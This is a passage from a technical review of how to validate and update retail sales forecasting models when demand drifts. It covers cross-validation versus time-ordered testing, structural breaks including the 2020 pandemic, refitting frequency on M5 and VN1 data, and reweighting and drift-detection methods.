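Cross-validation does as well as a time-ordered test, or slightly better, when the process is stable or its changes repeat. Random cross-validation fails when the mean moves, the case most like a sales trend. In that case, it understated the unexplained variance by almost 10 points on average. Splitting the data into consecutive blocks avoids most of this problem.

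The best test also depended on how much the dependence weakened over the whole series. When it weakened by less than about 6%, cross-validation and time-ordered tests were similarly accurate. Between 6% and 18%, time-ordered tests with several cut-off dates did best, and above 18%, testing on only the last tenth of the data did best. With a weakening of 10%, cross-validation was still better for series shorter than about 2,000 values. Rossmann's 942 days would be short by this standard, though Schnaubelt's result applies to a single series with a constant mean.

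Schnaubelt explains these results with an approximation for the simplest process, in which each value depends only on the previous one with strength φ. If the strength was $\varphi_t$ in the training period and is $\varphi_v$ in the validation period, then, leaving out a correction for curvature,

$$R^2 \approx \varphi_v^2 - (\varphi_v - \varphi_t)^2 - \frac{1 - \varphi_t^2}{n}$$

where n is the number of training values. The first term is the best possible score, the second is the loss from drift, and the third is the loss from having limited data. Suppose φ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Drift then costs 0.01, and limited data costs 0.75/n, so the two losses are equal at n = 75. With weekly sales, that is less than a year and a half. For shorter histories, cross-validation's larger training sets matter more than keeping the data in order.

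Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on American share prices from 1990 to 2015, with models that predicted which shares would do better than the median. Random cross-validation gave the least accurate estimates of performance for every model. For a random forest, its estimate of accuracy was typically off by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for the best time-ordered method. The difference is large for this task because models are typically right only about 54% of the time.

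### The temporal drift matrix

Rolling-origin evaluation usually tests each model only on the period right after its cut-off. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) test every model on every period and arrange the results in a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into K periods and train one model on everything up to the end of each period. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the performance on period j of the model trained through period i. To avoid testing on training rows, they hold out 30% of each period from all training. Tests on periods up to a model's cut-off use only the held-out rows, and tests on later periods use all rows.

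Here is the RMSE matrix for store A over its first year, divided into quarters. The model is the tree that uses the month number, and the middle month of each quarter is held out. Store B has the same values.

| Trained through | Tested on Q1 | Tested on Q2 | Tested on Q3 | Tested on Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 50.7 | 80.4 |
| Q2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 50.7 |
| Q3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
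| Q4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Each row shows one model's errors. The diagonal value is its error on unseen data from the last quarter of its training period, and the values to the right are its errors on later quarters. An increase along a row could mean that the later quarters are harder to forecast. Reading down a column avoids this ambiguity, because every model above the diagonal is tested on the same three months. In the last column, the error falls from 80.4 to 21.6 as the training data becomes more recent. With real sales, part of such a fall could also come from having more training data.

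Holzinger and Colletti summarise a matrix by its decay, which for an error measure is the average above the diagonal minus the average on it. For store A, the decay is 41.1 − 10.0 = 31.1. In their own tests, the models that were most accurate within the training period often lost the most accuracy later. On a century of American school portraits, the best image networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 79%, while a simple network fell from 69% to 62%. The best networks were still well ahead on average, so a large decay alone is not a reason to reject a model. On Amazon reviews, the models that predicted star ratings most accurately at first also deteriorated fastest, but on scientific abstracts most types of model lost about the same amount.

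They did not test sales forecasts, and the method would need some changes to work for them. The first cut-off should come after at least one full year of sales, or a model will do badly in December only because its training data had no December. The held-out rows should be whole weeks instead of single days. A retail chain could make separate matrices for growing and shrinking stores, and add one for bias, because RMSE doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. The analyst also has to decide whether an old model receives the latest sales as inputs. If it does, the matrix measures how quickly the fitted relationships go out of date. Otherwise, the errors also include the difficulty of forecasting further ahead.

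### The cost of holding back the latest sales

The matrix also shows how the usual validation split increases forecast error if the tree is not refitted on the held-out months. A tree trained on months 1 to 9 has an RMSE of 21.6 when validated on months 10 to 12. The same tree has an RMSE of 50.7 on months 13 to 15, because those months are three months further from the training data. Refitting the tree on all twelve months brings the RMSE for months 13 to 15 back down to 21.6.

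But this brings back Bojer's objection that nobody has tested the refitted model on new data. If promotions in the last quarter were recorded wrongly, the refit uses those records unchecked. With boosted trees, analysts also often stop adding trees when the validation error stops falling. The refit leaves no validation rows, so they have to reuse the earlier number of trees, which may not suit the larger training set. Analysts can partly guard against these problems by repeating the whole routine at earlier cut-off dates, choosing the settings, refitting, and scoring the refitted model on the weeks that follow. This tests the routine but can't detect a fault in the final model.

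The alternative, averaging the validated models, loses less of the recent data if they come from cross-validation, as they do for conventional models in Purucker and colleagues' benchmark. With the four quarters as folds, three of store A's trees forecast 220 for the next quarter, and the one trained without the last quarter forecasts 190. Their average is 212.5, a bias of −27.5, compared with −20 after a full refit and −50 without one. However, only one of the four validation tests forecasts forwards. The others fill gaps in the middle of the history or go backwards.

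How much recent data to hold back seems to depend on the size of the dataset. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on up to about ten million rows from eight datasets, four of them from TabReD. They tuned the models on either a later period or held-out rows from the training period. With small training sets, this choice made little difference. From around a million rows, neural networks tuned on rows from the training period could get worse on later data as the training set grew, even while they improved on data from the training period. LightGBM was less affected. Cai and Ye's datasets all had fewer than 430,000 rows, which may be why validating on old data hurt their results so little. A retailer with as much data as M5, which had over 50 million rows, has more reason to validate on recent sales.

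Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko also compared two uses of recent rows, choosing a model and training one. They made the shift stronger by limiting the older data, for example to flights from March to December 2020 when the test year was 2024. TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes the training rows as input, improved when they added recent rows but got worse as they added more of the older ones. A plain neural network whose settings they chose on the recent rows generally kept improving with more old data, and did about as well with 5,000 recent rows as with 40,000. They say it is still unclear how best to divide recent data, and suggest that refitting could help the plain network.

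For a chain of Rossmann's size, 5,000 rows is less than a week of sales. If that is enough to choose a model, most of the latest data could go into training. But M5 showed that errors shared by many series can make a short validation period misleading, so a sample of stores over several weeks would be a safer validation set than every store for a few days.

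## Sudden breaks: supermarket products and the 2020 pandemic

After a sudden break, the most useful sales records are those from the weeks since the break, but at first there are very few of them. Forecasters must decide how much to rely on these records and how much on a longer history that may be out of date. Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien (2019) studied this problem for ordinary supermarket products in *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change*. In 2020, the pandemic caused the same problem for retailers on a much larger scale.

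Huang and colleagues used weekly sales, prices and promotions published by IRI, a market research company. Their data cover 1,831 products over 202 weeks, in 28 categories such as beer and yogurt. The data for each category come from a different American store. They kept only products that sold in at least 90% of weeks. This leaves out most product launches and withdrawals, where the breaks are probably largest.

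### How supermarket sales break

They forecast each product with a regression on the logarithm of its sales. Without the calendar terms and the lagged prices and promotions, it is

$$\ln y_t = a + \tau t + \alpha_1 \ln y_{t-1} + \alpha_2 \ln y_{t-2} + \beta \ln p_t + \gamma F_t + \delta D_t + \dots + \varepsilon_t$$

where $p_t$ is the price, $F_t$ is 1 if the store advertises the product that week, and $D_t$ is 1 if it has a special display. The dots stand for the prices and promotions of competing products, which a Lasso regression selects. If β is −2, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 2%. A structural break is a change in any of these coefficients.

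Such changes have many causes. Shoppers may respond more strongly to discounts in a recession. When a chain introduces its own brand, demand for premium national brands becomes less sensitive to price, while demand for second-tier national brands becomes more sensitive. A shop may replace "buy one, get one free" with "second at half price" but record both simply as a promotion. Huang and colleagues expect most of these changes to be gradual, so they prefer the term "structural change".

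To find breaks, they used the Chow test, which checks whether separate regressions before and after a given date fit much better than a single one. They tried 152 dates in each 160-week window and counted a break if any p-value was below 0.001. More than 99% of the models had a break by this measure. Repeated testing alone would produce false alarms in at most about 15% of them, but the test also assumes independent errors with constant variance. Some dates left only four weeks on one side, where one unusual promotion could look like a break. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common real breaks are, and they ended up applying the remedies to nearly every product.

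### How much old data to keep

Suppose a product sold 100 units a week on average for 24 weeks, and its level changed eight weeks ago. Weekly noise has a standard deviation of 20, so its variance is 400. If we estimate the new level by averaging weekly sales, the expected squared error is the variance of that average plus the square of its bias.

The mean of the last eight weeks has no bias and a variance of 400/8 = 50, while the mean of all 32 weeks has a variance of 12.5. If the level rose to 120, the 32-week mean has an expected value of 105, a bias of −15 and an expected squared error of 12.5 + 225 = 237.5. If the level rose only to 104, its bias is −3 and its expected squared error is 21.5, less than half that of the eight-week mean.

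In general, with $n_1$ weeks before the break and $n_2$ after it, the old data help when the change in level is smaller than

$$d^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Here $d^*$ is about 8 units. It is also the standard error of the estimated break, the difference between the two periods' averages. A break too small to stand out from the noise is therefore usually one for which the old data are worth keeping.

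Averaging the forecasts from two windows is a compromise for when the size of the break is unknown:

| Forecast | Level rose to 120 | Level rose to 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 8 weeks | 50 | 50 |
| Mean of the last 16 weeks | 125 | 29 |
| Mean of all 32 weeks | 237.5 | 21.5 |
| Average of the 8-week and 32-week means | 78.1 | 24.1 |

In both cases, the average is close to the best choice, though never the best, and it beats a single 16-week window. The noise in the week being forecast adds 400 to every figure in the table. Even after the larger break, the RMSE against actual sales is 21.2 with the best window and 25.2 with the worst, so a better window can improve measured accuracy only modestly.

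### Intercept correction

Intercept correction keeps the model and shifts its forecasts. The forecaster fits the model on the full window, averages its most recent errors (actual minus forecast), and adds that average to every new forecast. In the example, if the level rose to 120, the model forecasts 105, the mean of all 32 weeks. Its last eight errors average +15, so the corrected forecast is 120.

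If a model forecasts only an average, adding the mean of its last eight weekly errors gives the mean of the last eight weeks' sales. The correction is more useful in a regression, because it adjusts the level of the forecast to recent weeks while the regression still estimates the effects of price and promotion from the whole history.

The correction works less well when those effects change. Suppose a product sells 100 units in an ordinary week and 150 in a promotion week, with a promotion every fourth week. Then promotions become less effective, and sales in promotion weeks fall to 120. The old model is still right in ordinary weeks but 30 units too high in promotion weeks, so its forecasts are 7.5 units too high on average. The correction subtracts 7.5 from every forecast, which makes the forecasts 7.5 too low in ordinary weeks and leaves them 22.5 too high in promotion weeks. The mean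 absolute error rises from 7.5 to 11.25.

Huang and colleagues corrected their forecasts using the average of the last 16 errors. Their model forecasts log sales, so adding a constant to its output multiplies the sales forecast. A 5% correction adds one unit to a forecast of 20 but ten to a forecast of 200, so a mistaken correction does the most damage during a large promotion.

### Combining estimation windows

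Their other remedy was to fit the same regression on ten windows and average the ten forecasts. The longest window contained all 160 weeks, the next left out the two oldest weeks, and so on down to the most recent 142.

These windows are too similar to help much with a recent break. If the level rose from 100 to 120 eight weeks ago, the expected mean of all 160 weeks is 101.0, and the average of the ten windows' expected means is 101.1. The method mainly reduces the influence of the 18 oldest weeks. Much shorter windows would adapt faster, but eight weeks of sales are too few to reliably fit a regression with dozens of coefficients.

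Forecasters can also combine methods and give more weight to those with small recent errors. Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018), in *Retail forecasting*, describe a comparison of 26 models for South Africa's total retail sales. No single model was best throughout, but combinations weighted this way forecast well across booms and recessions.

### Gains by horizon and category

Huang and colleagues tested both remedies from 18 forecast origins, two weeks apart, with future prices and promotions taken as known. The table shows how much each remedy changed the mean absolute error of a typical product, calculated from their published results:

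| Weeks forecast | Combining windows | Intercept correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.8% |
| 1 to 4 | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| 1 to 8 | −0.4% | 0.0% |

Combining windows gave a small but steady gain, while the benefit of intercept correction disappeared over longer horizons. Huang and colleagues emphasise larger gains in their conclusions, but these are measured against a simple method that some retailers use. That method smooths sales in ordinary weeks and adds the increase seen in the last promotion. Over eight weeks, combining windows lowered the scaled error (MASE) by 11.0% relative to this method, and intercept correction lowered it by 11.1%. But the regression without either remedy already lowered it by 10.8%, so nearly all the improvement came from modelling prices and promotions.

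The effects varied more between categories. Over eight weeks, intercept correction reduced the error by 5.1% for milk, 4.9% for peanut butter and 3.9% for yogurt, but increased it by 4.9% for hot dogs and 4.4% for soup. The effect of combining windows ranged only from a 2.9% reduction for face tissues to a 0.8% increase for margarine and butter. In the published table, combining windows reduced the error in 19 of the 28 categories and intercept correction in 13, although the counts in the text are 18 and 16. Some categories are small, with only 15 products for peanut butter and six for face tissues.

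Promotions explain part of this pattern. The store advertised hot dogs in 15.6% of weeks and peanut butter in 0.6%. Across all products, intercept correction raised the error in promotion weeks by about 3% and lowered it slightly in other weeks. Huang and colleagues suggest that large swings in promotional sales hide the bias that the correction is meant to estimate. Soup had fewer promotions than hot dogs, so something else must have contributed there. The correction may have carried errors from one season into the next, since 16 weeks is almost a third of a year.

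These results led to a mixed rule that combines windows in promotion weeks and corrects the intercept in the others. On 1,605 products from 28 other stores, the rule reduced the error by 1.2%. Intercept correction alone reduced it by 1.1%, so the more complex rule was only slightly better.

### Forecast errors in the spring of 2020

The pandemic caused several much larger breaks at once. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, report that some shops closed for weeks, while shoppers made fewer trips to the others and bought more each time. Sales of face masks, hand sanitiser, jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes jumped. Shops near offices and railway stations lost their commuters, and part of that demand moved online. A chain's total could therefore hide opposite breaks in different shops and channels, as it does for stores A and B.

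As of September 2021, Fildes and colleagues had found no published research on how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers. The clearest figures come from manufacturers that supply shops. *Blueprint for Managing Supply Chain Disruptions of Any Size*, a report by the supply chain software company E2open, covers the North American operations of makers of essential goods from January to August 2020. The manufacturers' weekly forecast error rose to almost 45% above its earlier level when panic buying began in March. By about mid-April it had settled at nearly 30% above the earlier level, and it stayed there through the summer.

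A single change in level cannot easily explain the lasting increase in error, because forecasters had months of new data by summer. Larger and less frequent purchases also make sales noisier, and neither intercept correction nor a shorter window can remove noise. E2open reports that its software reduced the error by 30% in the spring and 37% in the summer, but E2open sells that software and names no competing product in the report.

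*Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) compared forecasts of vaccine demand before and after the pandemic began. Every method became less accurate, even though the later models had more training data. Accuracy fell most for the most detailed series.

### What a validation set could have shown

A retailer that tested its model on the last months of 2019 would have found nothing wrong. Moving the forecast origin further back would not have helped, because no earlier period in its records contained a nationwide closure of shops. Adding the number of infections as an input would not have helped either, because that number was zero in every training row and the model could not have learned its effect on sales.

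Retailers could still have used earlier, smaller breaks to measure how quickly a method recovers. Most chains have records of shops that closed for refurbishment, lost customers to a new competitor or ran out of stock. A retailer can start a rolling test just before each of these events and count the weeks until the forecasts are accurate again. The test can show that a model fitted on three years of sales would take months to adjust to a lockdown, though it cannot predict the lockdown itself.

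Once the first wave had passed, ordinary validation became useful again. In *Forecasting interrupted time series*, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024) forecast pedestrian numbers in Melbourne one week ahead through six lockdowns. An ARIMA model with no lockdown data was wrong for the first few weeks of the initial lockdown, but only for a day or two at the start of each later one. Adding the official lockdown dates as an input helped a little, except around the first lockdown, when many people stayed at home before it began and avoided the city after it ended.

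In *PCAN* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues also had the advantage of earlier pandemic data. They forecast sales of coffee beans, croissants and two kinds of cup in a food retailer's 898 Shanghai shops, seven days at a time. Their neural network took infection counts and promotions as inputs. They trained it on sales up to April 2021, validated it on the next four months and tested it on September 2021 to 1 May 2022. All three periods included the pandemic, so they could use the validation set to check whether the model had learned to respond to new infections.

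The network was 87% accurate for coffee beans and 77% for croissants. The best alternative for each product reached 85% and 74%, and ARIMA only 53% and 47%. These averages cover eight months, including weeks with few restrictions, so they do not show how well any model coped with a sudden lockdown. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from the infection counts and how much from the network's design.

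### What retailers changed

Some forecasters discarded the old data. *Updating machine learning models to adapt to demand shifts* (2021), an article for demand planners, describes how consultants rebuilt a restaurant business's models from scratch after the lockdown. They accepted lower accuracy while they waited for new patterns to appear. This approach uses the shortest possible training window, so it discards information that may still hold, such as the difference between Monday and Saturday sales.

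A short window can produce larger errors than a long one after the disruption ends. In an invented example, a shop's sales fall from 100 units a week to 40 during an eight-week lockdown, then return to 100. During the lockdown, forecasts from the mean of the last eight weeks are 34 units too high on average, compared with 53 for the mean of the last 32. In the eight weeks after reopening, the short window's forecasts are 34 units too low on average, and the long window's are 15 too low. However, the long window's forecasts stay at 85 for the first 25 weeks after reopening, until the lockdown weeks begin to drop out. If the forecaster removes the lockdown weeks, both forecasts are 100 as soon as the shop reopens.

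Other companies looked for outside indicators. *DemandLens* (2025) reports that adding Covid-19 deaths to a model of a home product's sales reduced its percentage error by 27.3% on average between March and June 2020. A forecaster using the model live would have only the deaths reported so far or a forecast of later ones. Bain & Company's *Predicting consumer demand in an unpredictable world* describes a tool that included a "panic index" built from social media posts. The tool was more accurate than sales representatives' earlier estimates, but that comparison does not show how much the index contributed.

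In the first months of the pandemic, planners replaced many model forecasts with their own judgement. Fildes and colleagues consider this unavoidable but warn against abandoning models too early, because seasonal patterns may survive even when the level of sales changes. A planner could then adjust the level by hand and leave the seasonal pattern to the model, though Fildes and colleagues knew of no tested method for combining the two in this situation.

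### Whether to keep the pandemic months

The abnormal months can also damage forecasts a year later. A model that uses sales from the same week of the previous year would have forecast another rush for toilet paper in March 2021, and almost no sales in April 2021 for a store that was closed in April 2020.

Fildes and colleagues recommend first marking records that do not reflect demand. A closed shop and an empty shelf both produce zero sales, but when the shelf is empty, customers may have wanted more than usual. If a model treats those zeros as falling demand, the shop will order less of the products that ran out. Sales from the panic buying that emptied the shelves also need marking, because they are of little use for predicting demand in normal weeks.

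The remaining months contain real demand, some temporary and some lasting. For example, olive oil promotions sold extraordinary amounts early in the pandemic, probably because people were stocking up, while demand for hand sanitiser seemed likely to stay higher. Fildes and colleagues suggest adding an indicator that is 1 in the affected weeks and 0 otherwise. The forecaster sets it to 0 in future weeks if the effect is temporary and leaves it at 1 if the effect is lasting. Multiplying the indicator by the promotion input lets the effect of promotions change too. But each phase of the pandemic may need its own indicator, and each indicator adds coefficients to estimate from a few weeks of sales.

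Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar had that difficulty when they forecast monthly visitors to Australia. They added one input for the closed border and another for a gradual recovery. At the end of 2021, the model had only three months of data for estimating the speed of the recovery, and its forecasts for 2022 were far too high.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar also tried treating the disrupted months as missing and, separately, replacing them with the average of the same months in the three years before. Both methods gave reasonable forecasts once travel had resumed, but replacing the values made the forecasts look more certain than they were, because the model treated the averages as real observations. They favour indicators for disruptions with a simple, known pattern, and fast-adapting models for disruptions whose timing or effect is unclear. Treating the months as missing suits forecasters who only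 need to predict the period after the disruption. They compared the methods mainly by looking at graphs, and their examples, tourism and pedestrian traffic, do not involve stock-outs or hoarding.

The most direct retail evidence supports keeping the pandemic months in the data and adding information about them. *Enhancing deep learning for demand forecasting to address large data gaps* (2024) used sales from Charles Clinkard, a British footwear retailer, and added an input measuring how strict pandemic rules were in seven areas, including school closures and working from home. The input improved the forecasts of four neural networks at three levels of product detail. Tests with six models on official British retail sales gave similar results.

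Those results favour describing the restrictions to the model over leaving them out, but the best treatment may differ between products. Retailers now have sales data from after the restrictions, so they can check this with a time-ordered test. They would fit the same model with the pandemic months unchanged, with indicators added, and with those months removed, then compare the errors over a later full year. They should do this separately for products whose sales returned to their old level and products whose sales did not.

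## Refitting and reweighting: experiments on the M5 and VN1 sales data

In ordinary times, forecasters usually guard against drift by refitting their models often, because they assume a model trained on the newest sales will forecast best. But every refit takes computing time and can change forecasts that a shop has already used to plan its orders. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured how much accuracy frequent refits add, using ten global models: linear regression, four ensembles of decision trees and five neural networks.

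### Ten refitting schedules

Zanotti used 28,298 of the daily product-store series from M5 and weekly sales data from VN1, a forecasting competition held in 2024. The VN1 data cover 15,053 products sold by 46 retailers, mostly American online sellers. Each test covered a full year.

On M5, the models made a new 28-day forecast every day, and Zanotti tested refitting them every 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150, 180 or 364 days. On VN1, they made a new 13-week forecast every week, and the ten refitting intervals ranged from one week to 52. Each refit used the whole history up to that date. Between refits, the models kept their parameters but received the newest sales as inputs.

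The refitting schedule made little difference to the scaled error (RMSSE) of any model except CatBoost, one of the tree packages. Even when models were fitted only once, their error rose by less than 5%. On M5, the differences between schedules were not statistically significant, and on VN1 some of the less frequent schedules did significantly better than weekly refits. Prediction intervals, which retailers use to set safety stock, were more sensitive to the schedule. On M5, their error rose steadily with the time between refits, by up to 5% or 6%.

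Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, roughly as expected with 13 refits a year instead of 52. For neural networks on M5, the reduction levelled off at about 50%, probably because producing the daily forecasts took much of the remaining time. For a retailer of Walmart's size with daily data, Zanotti estimates an average cost of about $750,000 with weekly refits and $250,000 with a single fit.

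Zanotti attributes the small loss of accuracy to stable demand in both datasets, so the results do not show what happens under strong drift. The study also measures errors for single products, where random variation can hide a bias. If a product sells an average of one unit a day with Poisson variation, forecasts that are 5% too low raise the RMSE by only about 0.1%. But if every product's forecast is 5% too low, the forecast for the whole chain is also 5% too low. A test on store or chain totals might therefore show a benefit from frequent refits that this study could not.

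### Following a new level without a refit

A model that takes recent sales as inputs can adjust to a new level even if its parameters stay fixed. Suppose that a model fitted on sales of about 100 units a week uses the equation

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 30 + 0.7\,y_t$$

If sales settle at 150, the forecast for the next week rises to 135 without any refit, covering 35 of the 50-unit increase. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own forecasts as inputs, and each step brings the forecast closer to the old level of 100. The forecast for four weeks ahead is only 112.

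An equation without a fixed level can follow the whole change. For store A, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = 2y_t - y_{t-1}$ stays exact as long as the trend continues, so refitting it would not improve its forecasts.

Recent sales help less when the response to promotions changes. If promotions have become less effective, last week's sales without a promotion won't show it, so the old model will forecast too much for the next promotion. Tree models also need refitting when sales move outside the range in their training data, and a product label can tie a model to that product's old sales level.

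### Forecast stability

Retailers often forecast the same day many times before it arrives. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, examined how much these forecasts change from one origin to the next. Large revisions can force a company to alter its orders and make planners lose trust in the system. The measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage change:

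$$\text{sMAPC} = \frac{200}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{|b_t - a_t|}{|a_t| + |b_t|}$$

Here $a_t$ is the earlier forecast for day t, $b_t$ is the forecast for the same day from the next origin, and m is the number of days forecast from both origins. (Zanotti's text has a minus sign in the denominator, presumably a misprint, since an unchanged forecast would then make the denominator zero.) If Monday's forecast for a given day is 100 and Tuesday's is 110, the change is 9.5%.

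The forecasts of most global models became more stable or did not change in stability when the models were refitted less often. Part of the gain arises because weekly refitting on VN1 puts a refit between every pair of consecutive forecasts, while refitting every eight weeks puts one between only one pair in eight. Zanotti recommends refitting about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and says that eight weeks is usually acceptable for weekly data.

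Stability has no value if the forecasts are wrong. The tree fitted on store A's first year forecasts 220 for every later month, so its sMAPC is zero even though its bias keeps growing.

Local models seem to need more frequent updating than global ones. When Zanotti fitted exponential smoothing separately to each M5 series, forecasts became more stable but steadily less accurate as the time between refits grew. In Foresight, a journal for practising forecasters, Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025) describe a remedy that takes less computation than a full refit. On nearly 50,000 series, they varied how often they chose a new exponential smoothing model, from every period to once a year, and what they re-estimated in between. Accuracy suffered only when they re-estimated nothing. Updating just the starting values of the level, trend and seasonal pattern was enough to prevent the loss.

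### Why the no-change forecast did well in VN1

In the VN1 competition itself, more than 250 individuals and teams forecast sales for 13 weeks. The organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, describes the results in Foresight. The score added the total absolute error to the absolute value of the total bias, both as a share of actual sales:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum|f-d|}{\sum d} + \frac{|\sum(f-d)|}{\sum d}$$

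where f is the forecast and d is the actual demand. The winners scored 46.4% with a combination of LightGBM, a seasonal ARIMA model and a seasonal index. Repeating the last known week's sales scored 50.7%, and the one contestant who submitted this forecast finished 12th. The average of the last 12 weeks scored 80.5%.

This happened because contestants had sales up to 1 January 2024 and had to forecast from 8 January to 1 April, so the 12-week average included the Christmas season. Suppose a seller's sales are 160 units a week for ten weeks before Christmas and 100 in every other week. At the start of January, the 12-week average is 150. If sales then stay at 100, the average's forecasts are 50% too high, and its score is 100% because the scoring counts a shared bias twice, while the no-change forecast is exact. Vandeput thinks the no-change forecast would probably not have done so well a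 few weeks later.

VN1's practice phase made the problem worse because it covered October to December 2023. Contestants who chose a model by its practice score had tested it on the run-up to Christmas and then used it for the weeks afterwards. Their data went back to July 2020, so they could have tested on three earlier first quarters instead.

### Weighting old data by age

Frequent refits may have changed so little partly because Zanotti kept all the old data. An extra week adds only 0.6% to a history of 157 weeks, and each old row counts as much as each new one. Weighting instead gives some rows more influence on the fit than others.

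Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, use two weighting schemes. For a row that is k steps older than the newest of n rows, the weights are

$$0.9^{k+1} \;\text{ (exponential)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.9\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) \;\text{ (linear)}$$

With exponential weights, a row 22 steps old counts less than a tenth as much as the newest row. On daily sales, the model would give almost no weight to sales more than a month old, including those from the previous Christmas.

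Liu and colleagues then combine a LightGBM model trained on all the data with another trained on the last 200 values of each series. Their first method, error contribution weighting, sets the weights according to the two models' latest errors:

$$\hat{y}_i = w_i\,\hat{y}^{\,\text{recent}}_i + (1-w_i)\,\hat{y}^{\,\text{all}}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{(e^{\,\text{all}}_{i-1})^2}{(e^{\,\text{all}}_{i-1})^2 + (e^{\,\text{recent}}_{i-1})^2}$$

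where e is actual sales minus the forecast. Suppose the full-history model forecasts 105, the recent one forecasts 118, and actual sales are 120. The squared errors are 225 and 4, so the recent model gets 98% of the weight in the next period. If sales then happen to be 104 while both models repeat their forecasts, its weight falls to 0.5%. A single unusual week can therefore reverse the weights, which is a serious weakness for noisy product sales.

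The second method, gradient descent weighting, starts with a weight of 0.5 for each model and adjusts it in small steps:

$$w \leftarrow w + 2\eta\,\hat{y}\,(y - \hat{y}^{\,\text{combined}}), \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is that model's own forecast. The published equation uses the squared error instead of the plain error, but then the weights could never fall when forecasts are positive. The two weights need not add up to one, so the method can also raise or lower the overall level of the forecasts. The size of each step depends on the units of sales. In the same example, the recent model's weight would jump from 0.5 to about 20.6 after one week, but only to 0.502 if the analyst first divided all sales by 100.

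Liu and colleagues tested these methods on simulated series, with 2,000 series for each of three kinds of drift. In sudden drift, one simulated series replaces another at a single point, and in incremental drift the first fades into the second. In gradual drift, values come from either series at random, with a growing share from the second. The table gives the average RMSE for forecasts one step ahead:

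| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, all data | 0.924 | 0.871 | 1.304 |
| LightGBM, last 200 values | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.907 |
| LightGBM, all data, exponential weights | 0.738 | 0.624 | 1.029 |
| Best simple statistical model | 0.552 | 0.560 | 0.785 |
| Error contribution weighting | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.772 |
| Gradient descent weighting | 0.406 | 0.363 | 0.717 |

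Gradient descent weighting was the most accurate method in every case, with errors 26%, 35% and 9% lower than those of the best simple model. Its gains over plain LightGBM were larger, partly because LightGBM was a weak baseline for this data, which came from an autoregressive process that simple autoregressive models fit naturally.

It is less clear how well the simulation represents concept drift. Liu and colleagues say the same process generates both halves of each series, with different starting values and random numbers. Taken literally, this means that past values relate to future ones in the same way before and after a sudden drift. They report no results on real series because they knew of no public dataset with enough examples of all three kinds of drift. A retailer forecasting 28 days ahead would also have to wait four weeks to learn the error that is used to set the next weight.

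### Weighting past periods by usefulness

The most recent period is not always the most useful one, as VN1 showed. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, present RIDER, a method that estimates from the data how much each past period should count. It fits the model by minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\hat{L}_{T+1-k}(\theta)$$

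where $\hat{L}_{T+1-k}$ is the average loss in the period k steps before the one to be forecast, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the weights $\beta_k$ are never negative and add up to one.

The best weights balance the mismatch between past and future periods against sampling noise, which grows when a few periods carry most of the weight. Choosing a window after a structural break involves the same tradeoff. If noise dominates, it is best to pool all rows equally. If drift dominates, the best weights depend on how the changes are linked over time. When each period's change depends only on the one before, the latest period gets extra weight and the others share the rest equally. A slightly more complex dependence gives exponential weights.

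RIDER estimates the weights by comparing averages from different periods. Suppose promotions raised a shop's sales by 50% in November two years ago, by 20% last November and by 44% this November. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce this year's figure, since 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44. The shop could then apply the same weights to the two earlier Decembers to forecast the coming one. When there are several such averages, RIDER uses the weights that fit them best overall.

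Jeong and colleagues did this with New York taxi rides. They forecast journey times for late December 2022 from the same weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and used travel speeds in November to estimate the weights. The pandemic year 2020 usually received no weight, and 2019 received slightly more than 2021. The forecasts were more accurate than those from pooling the three years or using only 2021. On share price volatility, RIDER beat equal weighting but did about as well as ordinary exponential weights. These experiments used no sales data.

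The taxi result suggests that retailers have an alternative to deciding by hand whether to keep the pandemic months. But RIDER assumes that the analyst has already accounted for trends and seasons and that the remaining changes are random. A weighted average of store A's past sales cannot exceed 220, so reweighting alone cannot make a model that forecasts such an average follow the store's trend.

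### Refitting after an alarm

Instead of following a schedule, a retailer can refit a model when a detector reports a change. Alam, Abdul Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe a system for supply chains that combines four detectors:

1. An error monitor compares the recent RMSE with the RMSE from a stable period.
2. Statistical tests compare the distributions of the inputs.
3. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce the model's usual errors, flags errors that it reproduces badly.
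4. A CUSUM chart adds up errors over time, so that small errors in the same direction accumulate.

The system reports drift if at least three of the four agree. It then uses SHAP, a method for dividing a forecast among a model's inputs, to find which inputs' contributions have changed. It adds up these changes from products to stores and regions to show how widespread the problem is. The system refits only the products whose errors have grown most, usually 15% to 20% of all products, on the last 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of data.

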